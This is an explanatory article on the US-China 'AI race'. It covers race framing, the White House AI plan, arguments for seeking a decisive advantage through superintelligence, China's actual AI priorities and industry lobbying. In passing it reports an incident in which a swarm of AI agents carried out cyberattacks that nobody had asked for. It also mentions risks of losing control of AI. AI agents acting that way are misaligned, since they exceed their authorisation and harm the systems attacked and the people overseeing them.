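# The US-China AI race: what it is and whether it can be won

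## The contest and how it came to be called a race

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and for about a decade both governments have treated it as a source of national power. American politicians, officials and company heads usually call the rivalry a race, which implies a finish line, one winner and one loser. This description, known as race framing, has become a standard argument in Washington for building data centres quickly, keeping advanced chips from China and regulating AI lightly.

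### The technology

Today's leading AI systems are models, which are programs that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. During training, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other material through the model, and the process adjusts billions of internal numbers, known as parameters or weights, until the outputs become useful. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Nearly all of them come from private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

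Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips, which companies install in very large numbers in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describing compute as "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". Chips are also physical goods that few companies can make, so a government can try to withhold them from a rival, which is much harder to do with ideas.

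An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Other developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that open models let start-ups avoid depending on one supplier, let organisations use sensitive data without sending it to an outside company, and let academics run proper experiments. It also says open models have "geostrategic value", because they could become the standard in business and research around the world. However, rivals can download them too, which is a drawback for a country trying to stay ahead.

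Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar a little higher, at the level of the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows when either will arrive. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI experts in 2023, and the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have since moved much closer, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few maintaining that it is already here.

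AGI and superintelligence tend to appear together in these debates because of the hypothesis that one might lead to the other. AI systems already help write the software for new AI systems. If they became good enough to do most of the research, each generation could build a better successor, which would do the research faster still. The loop might extend to designing and mass-producing AI chips. Researchers call this runaway process an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice. Rendall and colleagues take the hypothesis seriously but call the future course of AI highly uncertain.

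Governments had reasons to care about AI well before anyone in office talked about superintelligence. They hope AI will raise productivity across many industries at once, as electricity did, and help discover new drugs and materials. Militaries can already use it to sift raw intelligence data, and it helps both attackers and defenders in cyberspace. American officials expect it to speed up planning, logistics and decisions in battle and to guide weapons that operate on their own. Much of this military work relies on the same chips and general models as civilian uses, which makes it difficult to treat trade in AI as ordinary commerce.

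### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national plan for AI. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and committed to building China's first-mover advantage, which is what a country gains by reaching a technology first rather than second. China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

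The 2030 target became a regular part of the American debate. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics, delivered its final report to Congress and the President on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They judged China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and said they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They asked for $40 billion in federal research money, which they called a modest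 down payment. They argued that the United States had to win the competition with China, but should "race together with partners" on projects such as finding vaccines.

On 7 October 2022 the United States went beyond spending and announced limits on China's ability to buy advanced chips or make its own. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave mainly military reasons, from weapons design to faster battlefield decisions. One of its officials also cited China's wish to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

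Until 2024, officials talked about AI in general. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

By early 2025 politicians in both parties were using the language of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples: Joe Biden insisted in his farewell address on 15 January that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI, and at a Senate hearing that May the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. On 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1, which seemed to rival the best American systems at a fraction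 of the cost. Investors were alarmed, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*), although he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

The administration published its own strategy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on 23 July 2025 (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025). A year later, Trump told the broadcaster CNBC, "I really think whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 3 July 2026).

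The best-known version came on 13 September 2026, at Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. The day before, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly agreed. A reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

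### What the White House set out to win

In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House declares that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its reason is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This ecosystem includes chips, data centres, models, applications and everyone who builds on them. Foreign companies and governments that rely on American technology pay American suppliers and adopt American standards. The White House warns that these customers will turn to rivals if American firms cannot meet the demand.

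The means come under three headings. The first is faster innovation, mostly through removing rules. Federal agencies are to find and revise or repeal regulations that hinder AI, and to consider withholding some AI funding from states whose AI laws are too burdensome. Much of this programme is about using AI more than inventing it. The White House says slow adoption, particularly in large organisations and fields such as health care, is the main obstacle to getting value from AI, ahead of any shortage of models or tools. It wants the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively, and asks defence and intelligence officials to keep comparing America's adoption with that of its rivals.

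Infrastructure is the second heading. AI needs chip factories, data centres and much more electricity. The White House says American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. Its proposals include speeding up environmental permits, providing federal land for data centres, keeping existing power stations open and bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States.

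Under the third heading, which covers the rest of the world, the government is to help companies export complete packages of American AI, from hardware to applications, to any country willing to join an American-led alliance. It is also to keep advanced compute from adversaries by tightening enforcement of the chip controls, extending them to more of the components used in chipmaking machines, and pressing allies to adopt matching rules. These aims are hard to reconcile with the encouragement of open-weight models under the first heading, because anyone, including Chinese laboratories, can download such models. The plan does not explain how to spread American models everywhere while preventing rivals from "free-riding" on them.

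The document calls for more than speed. It funds research into why models behave as they do, which it acknowledges developers often cannot explain, and asks government scientists to test whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological and other weapons. But these measures are secondary to the plan's stated purpose of dominance.

The White House's comparison with the space race fits its own AI plan poorly. The contest to put people on the Moon had a clear end, but the plan names no event, date or score that would mean the United States had won. In the opening passage, Trump describes the goal as to "achieve and maintain" technological dominance, which is a position that a country can lose after reaching it. The terms AGI and superintelligence do not appear in the plan.

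### One word for two contests

People who say "the AI race" can mean different things. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that companies and governments might be racing to use AI in the economy, to build robots, or to create AGI. The important distinction for whether anyone can win is between keeping a general technological lead and reaching AGI or superintelligence first.

The White House plan describes a general lead, which means having better models, more compute, wider adoption and more foreign customers than the rival. Such a lead is a matter of degree. A country can be ahead in chips and behind in electricity, or lose its advantage one year and regain it the next. The benefits are proportional to the lead, and the country in second place still has capable AI. This kind of competition is familiar from other industries and has no obvious end.

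The idea of a race to superintelligence is that the first country to cross a threshold could use AI to improve AI so quickly that its rival never catches up. That country would gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. On this view, a small margin at the right moment could matter more than years of leading in exports or factory robots. Unlike a general lead, a decisive advantage of this kind depends on the intelligence explosion, or something much like it, happening and on the winner being able to turn its AI into power over other states.

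In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, observes that the United States tends to define the contest as a race to AGI. He asks how anyone would know that AGI had arrived, and what would happen in the months before the second country reached it. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had estimated that China was perhaps three to six months behind. How much such a lead matters depends on the kind of contest. A general lead of six months helps a country sell products and equip its army. In a race to superintelligence, the same lead could be decisive or make no difference, depending on how fast AI improves once it passes the threshold.

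Political arguments blur the race to AGI with the contest for a general lead in AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report that Altman and Amodei have both tied the prospects of a more democratic world to democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has used the AGI race with China to argue against rules on training models with copyrighted material. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also include the White House plan among the calls for an AGI race because of its title and its demand that America win, although its contents concern a general lead. They doubted that a race to AGI had begun. A writer quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) holds that there is such a race, but that it is mostly between American companies.

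Trump's sentence in Doonbeg could refer to either contest. His remarks to CNBC in July point to a general lead, since he spoke of being "number one" as something the country already was. Yet "whoever wins AI wins" implies a final result, which is more than being ahead on a given day. Evidence that the United States has more chips or better models supports the claim that it leads, but does little to show that reaching superintelligence first would bring lasting dominance. A person can accept that America should try to stay ahead while rejecting the idea that it could ever win permanently. Whether the race can be won depends on which contest the speaker means.

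## What winning would mean and the case for trying

The fullest case for racing is about superintelligence, and its main statements date from 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, which Fortune (2025) credits with making him known far outside AI safety circles. Its chapter on China is titled *The Free World Must Prevail*. In October, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should lead in AI, and in November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI programme.

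The argument for trying to win has four steps: AI may begin to improve itself; a small lead may then grow into a decisive advantage; it would be intolerable for an authoritarian country to have that advantage; and a comfortable lead would give a democracy time to make AI safe.

### From a small lead to a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner expects AGI to take over the work of AI researchers, with vastly superhuman systems following about a year later, according to a *Summary of Situational Awareness*. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and that one generation of models might be building the next without human help in as little as one or two years. If AI does the research, the country with the best AI also has the best researchers, so its lead could widen, which Amodei calls a "runaway advantage". In most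 other industries, the country behind has the easier job because it can copy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea of a decisive advantage in 2014. He meant a technological lead sufficient for "complete world domination", according to a letter by the writer Dan Wang that Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that technology can have this effect. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but had weapons and sensors that Aschenbrenner estimates were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could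 give as large a military advantage, because billions of automated scientists might fit a century of military invention into less than a decade.

The comparison with the Gulf War depends heavily on how fast military technology advances. At ten times the usual rate, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the Gulf War gap, but a lead of six months equals only five years. A six-month lead would match the Gulf War gap only if progress were 40 to 60 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner says a lead of months could be decisive, but only if the intelligence explosion is rapid, so that the leader has superhuman systems while its rival's are still at about human level.

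By the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had already built its aircraft and guided bombs and trained people to use them, whereas a country with a new superintelligence would still have to manufacture the weapons its AI designed. Aschenbrenner responds that robots would build the factories, and that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces before any new weapons were ready. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent, while Amodei says only that he is not sure the deterrent would hold.

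Wang doubts the whole idea of winning. Chinese laboratories trail American ones, but not by years, so he expects them to follow closely if an American company reaches superintelligence. Unless superintelligence gave the United States a decisive advantage immediately, it would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Roggeveen thinks the bomb is an ambiguous precedent. The Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built one first, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made so much difference during the Cold War. In his view, the value of being first depends partly on whether the two countries are already fighting for survival.

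### Why a democracy should get there first

Dictators need soldiers, police and informers, who may refuse an order or change sides. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear that AI could remove this check by letting a ruler watch everyone and enforce his will with machines that always obey. Aschenbrenner concludes that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants a world where people can keep disagreeing and correcting mistakes.

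Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI as the next threat, because the technology needs so few operators that an elected government might use it against its own citizens.

The fear of Chinese domination is a good reason to stop China from winning, but that does not require America to win. If neither country could overpower the other, China could not impose its system abroad. Aschenbrenner thinks such a balance would be dangerous while new weapons kept upsetting it. Amodei adds that even under a stable balance, each power could use AI to crush dissent at home. An American victory might not prevent that either. Aschenbrenner would promise a defeated China that nobody would interfere in its affairs, though Amodei wants a coalition of democracies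 strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

Both men also want a lead for the sake of safety. Aschenbrenner expects serious difficulty with alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or divert much of their compute to safety research. He argues that a two-year lead would leave enough time for this, but a two-month lead would not. He calls hopes for a treaty "fanciful", since either side could gain an enormous advantage by secretly starting a crash programme. He would instead negotiate once it is clear that the United States will win, when he expects China to accept limits in exchange for being left alone and sharing the peaceful benefits. Critics doubt that a country in a race would ever give up any of its lead to be more careful.

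In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" for democracies to gain the lead. They would secure their supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of its other benefits to any country that supported them. Eventually even their worst adversaries would do better by joining than by competing. Amodei thought this might turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one, though he called it a guess and expected it to be very difficult.

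The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, makes a more concrete proposal. The first of its 32 recommendations is an AGI programme, under which the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill orders for it before other orders.

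The commissioners defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. They did not explain in the recommendation how anyone would recognise it or what the United States would do with it. The Manhattan Project's engineers, by contrast, knew they had finished when a bomb exploded. The White House's AI plan, published eight months later, contains no Manhattan Project for AGI.

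### What has changed since 2024

Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI, and does not appear to have revised his argument. Philipp Dubach compared his forecasts with events in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026). Dubach found that eight predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, including that electricity would limit the American build-out more than chips would. Eight others had failed, including that democracies would form a coalition and that export controls would tighten. Those failures weaken the case for racing more than a missed technical forecast would, because the coalition was supposed to hold the healthy lead and use it to enforce safety.

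Amodei has changed his mind about speed. In January 2026 he still called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because he thought authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could enforce an agreement. He hoped instead that denying China chips would delay it by a few years, giving democracies time to build AI more carefully. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) no longer thought it was enough for companies to disclose their safety tests, and wanted to block the release of models that failed them.

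His September call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave two reasons. Progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating limits among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance could be verified.

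Amodei still wants America to stay ahead, and thinks it could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he asks Washington to deny China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. It is hard to persuade China to join a slowdown while also trying to keep it behind.

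### Other accounts of the prize

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has also dropped the idea of a finish line. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) objects that "race" wrongly suggests a point at which one side conclusively wins. Anthropic expects a continuing contest over who has the best models, who adopts AI most effectively at home, whose AI the rest of the world uses and who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. It still wants a US lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier models by 2028, because it considers models the most important area and expects better ones to help a country in the other three.

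Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND put less weight on the frontier. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, based on their Foreign Affairs article *The Real AI Race*, they describe five races.

| Race | What success would look like | What stands in America's way |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Reaching AGI first and protecting the lead | Chinese models are only months behind |
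| National security | Turning new models into a military and intelligence edge, with people and machines working together | Slow procurement and late access to the best models |
| The economy | Higher productivity across industries, with help for displaced workers | China is ahead in industrial robots and automated factories |
| The global tech stack | Most of the world using American chips, data centres and standards | China offers poorer countries cheap systems that are good enough |
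| The race to the bottom | Avoiding it, with neither country cutting corners on safety | Both countries are tempted to rush |

Only the innovation race has something like a finish line, and Kahl and Mitre think that finishing first may not be decisive, since frontier models are becoming easier to obtain. They expect victory to depend on who uses the technology best. Both countries could raise productivity, and they can avoid a race to the bottom only by working together. The contest over the tech stack is closer to a fight over market share. David Sacks said that America would be winning if 80% of the world used American technology and losing if 80% used China's.

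These different prizes lead to opposite policies. Sacks cited the need to win when he defended selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Aschenbrenner, who also wants America to win, insists on building the big data centres at home rather than "in dictatorships that offer easy money".

### Whether both countries can have it

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong argue that one country's gain in AI need not be the other's loss. They use two terms from economics. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a barrel of oil, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, as a cinema does by selling tickets. Babic and Wong say a race is normally for something rivalrous but not excludable, so getting there first matters because only one side can have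 it and nobody can keep others from it.

Babic and Wong think AI is excludable, since OpenAI cut off users in China, but not strictly rivalrous, because anyone can run DeepSeek's open-weight models without taking them away from anyone else. They therefore compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag if they work together but only a rabbit if they go alone. For the United States and China, the stag would include profitable trade in AI and fewer dangerous misunderstandings.

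This describes a model well, because a model is information and costs little to copy. It is less true of the chips that run it, because a chip in an American data centre cannot also be in a Chinese one. It is least true of military uses, where the value of a technology depends on being better than the opponent. A missile that can get past an enemy's defences loses much of its value once the enemy improves them. Two armies that adopt equally good AI may both spend heavily without becoming any safer.

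In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. Both sides can have such a model, but an attacker can use a flaw only until the defender repairs it, so it matters which side gets one first.

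The economic properties of AI do not determine which game the countries are playing either. In a stag hunt, each side prefers cooperating to going alone if it trusts the other to cooperate. But a government that believed a decisive advantage was possible might prefer to seize it while its rival held back. The two countries still share some interests, even in military affairs, since neither benefits from a war that starts by mistake. In medicine or science, a discovery in one country can help people in both. A decisive advantage clearly cannot be shared, because two countries cannot each impose their will on the other.

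### Five conditions

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". In *The Race to What?* (2026) he asks which capabilities a country needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a lead in AI models would turn into military domination, how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone assumes that the United States would still control AI that powerful.

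Bauschard's questions, Wang's doubts about the finish line and Babic and Wong's point about sharing suggest five conditions for a race that a country can win permanently:

1. A recognisable end: both governments could tell when one of them had won.
2. An exclusive prize: the winner would gain something that the other country could not also get by arriving later.
3. A lasting lead: the winner would stay ahead long enough to make its advantage permanent, despite copying, theft and the rival's own research.
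4. A lead that converts into power: better AI would let the winner impose its will on a rival that still had its own factories, armed forces and nuclear weapons.
5. A winner better off than under mutual restraint: after the costs and dangers of racing, including war and loss of control, the winner would be in a better position than if both countries had held back.

Reaching superintelligence first would bring lasting dominance only if all five conditions hold. A country that just wants to keep a general lead does not have to meet all of them.

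Advocates of racing have arguments for most of these conditions. They expect self-improving AI to make a lead last, and they cite the Gulf War to show how a lead converts into power. Their fear of Chinese rule is a weaker argument for the fifth condition, which compares winning with restraint, because it is a reason to prefer winning to losing. Aschenbrenner addresses this by denying that restraint is achievable. Amodei agreed in January 2026, but by September he thought governments should at least try restraint.

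## Whether China is running the same race, and what the claim does to policy

The claim that restraint is impossible depends on the assumption that China's leaders want superintelligence as much as Aschenbrenner expects, and would pursue it even if the United States held back. China's published plans instead emphasize using AI throughout the economy, and some researchers think the United States is largely alone in racing to superintelligence. American companies have cited the race when asking for government contracts, lighter regulation and looser copyright rules.

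### What Beijing wants from AI

Kyle Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee on 16 April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They see AI as a general-purpose technology and want to use it in manufacturing, health care, science, education and government services.

The main programme for this is AI Plus. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people.

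Chan describes several races that China is running instead. Its laboratories compete on efficiency, for example by designing models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They compete for users worldwide by releasing open-weight models that cost little or nothing to use. China also wants to lead in robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world, which suits a country with many factories and electronics suppliers. It is also trying to make nearly everything in the chip supply chain at home, an effort Chan compares to the Manhattan Project.

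Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes these choices to constraints on Chinese industry and to Beijing's own priorities. Which is stronger matters, because a government that prefers useful AI might ignore superintelligence even if it could pursue it, while one that is short of chips might start racing once it had enough. Chan says the laboratories work on efficiency largely out of necessity. The chip programme is ambiguous, because China needs its own advanced chips to carry out AI Plus under American export controls, but would also need them for a serious attempt at superintelligence.

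China's 2030 target still comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI, according to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026). President Xi Jinping also talks about AI in competitive terms. In translations quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Peking University law professor Gilad Abiri, Xi told the Politburo in 2018 to take the "high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. But the official headline for that session also called for a strong orientation towards applications. Xi's words show that he wants China to be a leading AI power that does not depend on foreign suppliers, but not that he expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest.

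An army can also want better drones and cyberweapons without believing in an intelligence explosion. Chan says China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence, which is a good reason for the United States to care about its general lead.

### Companies that do want AGI

Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in their government's plans. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's primary objective, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba with Meta among the established companies that explicitly seek superintelligence. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for a new model and what it described as China's most powerful AI chip, according to ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new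 powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026). Osawa's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three new entrants from other parts of the technology industry that have begun developing large language models from scratch.

Chinese researchers disagree about how to reach AGI. Many American laboratories are trying to get there by training larger language models with more compute. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that this will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that AGI will have to interact with the physical world through some kind of body. If they are right, work on robots is also work on AGI, and it becomes hard to separate China's practical aims from the more ambitious ones.

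Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. This gap is better evidence of what Chinese labs can afford than of what they want.

### How much of the story is American

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the governance of frontier AI, has made the fullest case that China is not in the race. He concludes, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

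Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out their evidence in a 2025 article for The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers are not convinced that AGI is close, and think current methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. The country's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and there is no sign of a Manhattan Project for it. When Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched the performance of leading Western ones, the government had a natural opportunity to start such a project, but it promoted wider use of AI instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies. Transformer adds that Beijing has not gathered the country's compute into one place, as a serious state-led attempt would require.

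Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also point to China's work on safety, such as an association launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. This is weaker evidence, because a country can study the dangers of AGI while trying to build it, as several American companies do.

The main difficulty with the argument is that Beijing makes its decisions in private. Abiri notes that outsiders have to infer the government's intentions from public statements and rule changes. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not appear to be racing, but add "at any rate in public". A government that expected superintelligence to bring dominance would have good reason to keep quiet about it, as the United States did about the atomic bomb.

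Some signs point the other way. *The three main doctrines* mentions that the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan and that officials advised AI leaders about foreign travel. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Chan, testifying six months after that report, acknowledged the ambitions of Alibaba and DeepSeek but still concluded that Chinese policymakers had other goals. Money for the AI industry would serve those goals too. Secrecy also cannot explain everything, since a huge training project would need chips, electricity and data centres, which are harder to hide than a decision.

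The White House's 2025 AI plan does not mention AGI either, and Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has even let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Judged only by its official plans, the United States would not be racing to superintelligence, but its leading companies are openly trying to build it first.

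The absence of a Chinese state programme does not settle whether China is racing, because several Chinese companies want AGI and the government, though it mostly wants other things from AI, has not ruled AGI out. But those companies have less compute than American ones, and their efforts fall short of a national drive for superintelligence. Mutual restraint looks less hopeless than Aschenbrenner assumes, because a government that has not committed itself to building superintelligence first would give up less by agreeing to it.

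### What American companies asked for

The idea of a Chinese AGI programme had reached Washington by 2017. That year, the New Yorker reported, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Many later examples appear in Transformer, in Abiri, and in Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026).

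| When | Who used the argument, and to whom | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman, to intelligence officials | Government money for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | No restrictions on American work in areas such as facial recognition |
| Early 2020s | The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI, to the government and Congress | More military spending on AI |
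| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, to Californians | Defeat of SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for powerful models |
| 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | Faster data-centre construction, relief from state AI laws and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, to the public | No patchwork of state AI laws |

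OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission and invoked it in every proposal. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race a critical asset for American AI companies because it combines economic and security goals, which attracts government support.

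Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, whereas Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

It is hard to measure how much all this achieved. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale AI won large contracts, but the military had its own reasons for wanting AI. The attempt to stop states from regulating AI shows the limits of the argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a larger bill. The head of one trade group called the ban important in the race against China, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand, but the ban did not become law.

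A company's financial interest in a claim does not make the claim false. Transformer accepts that some people who talk about the race sincerely believe in it, and Amodei has asked for rules that would slow his own company down. The critics are also less independent of one another than they may seem, since the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Still, the lobbying record shows that the race became a general-purpose argument that people could use without presenting evidence about China.

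### Deregulation and the December bills

The title *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is a play on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Abiri attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says this belief assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the faster country will be safer.

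Abiri rejects all three. He argues that a lead would not last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD rather than killing the car industry. As for safety, he expects unregulated AI to help adversaries with cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term and to put biological weapons within reach of more people later. Eventually, countries would rush to use AGI they could not control. If each country drops its safeguards because it fears the other, both end up in more danger.

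Abiri's point about innovation works better for some rules than for others. Requiring a company to publish its safety tests might delay it very little. A regulator with the power to refuse permission for a new model will sometimes cause delays, as intended. To defend that kind of rule, Abiri has to rely on his other two arguments, that the lost time would not have produced a lasting lead and that avoiding the danger matters more.

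He sees a similar pattern in Beijing. In July 2023 China dropped a proposal to license all generative AI services in advance, and Reuters judged the final rules far less onerous than the draft. The government relaxed the rules to help its companies, but it kept its security assessments and strict controls on content.

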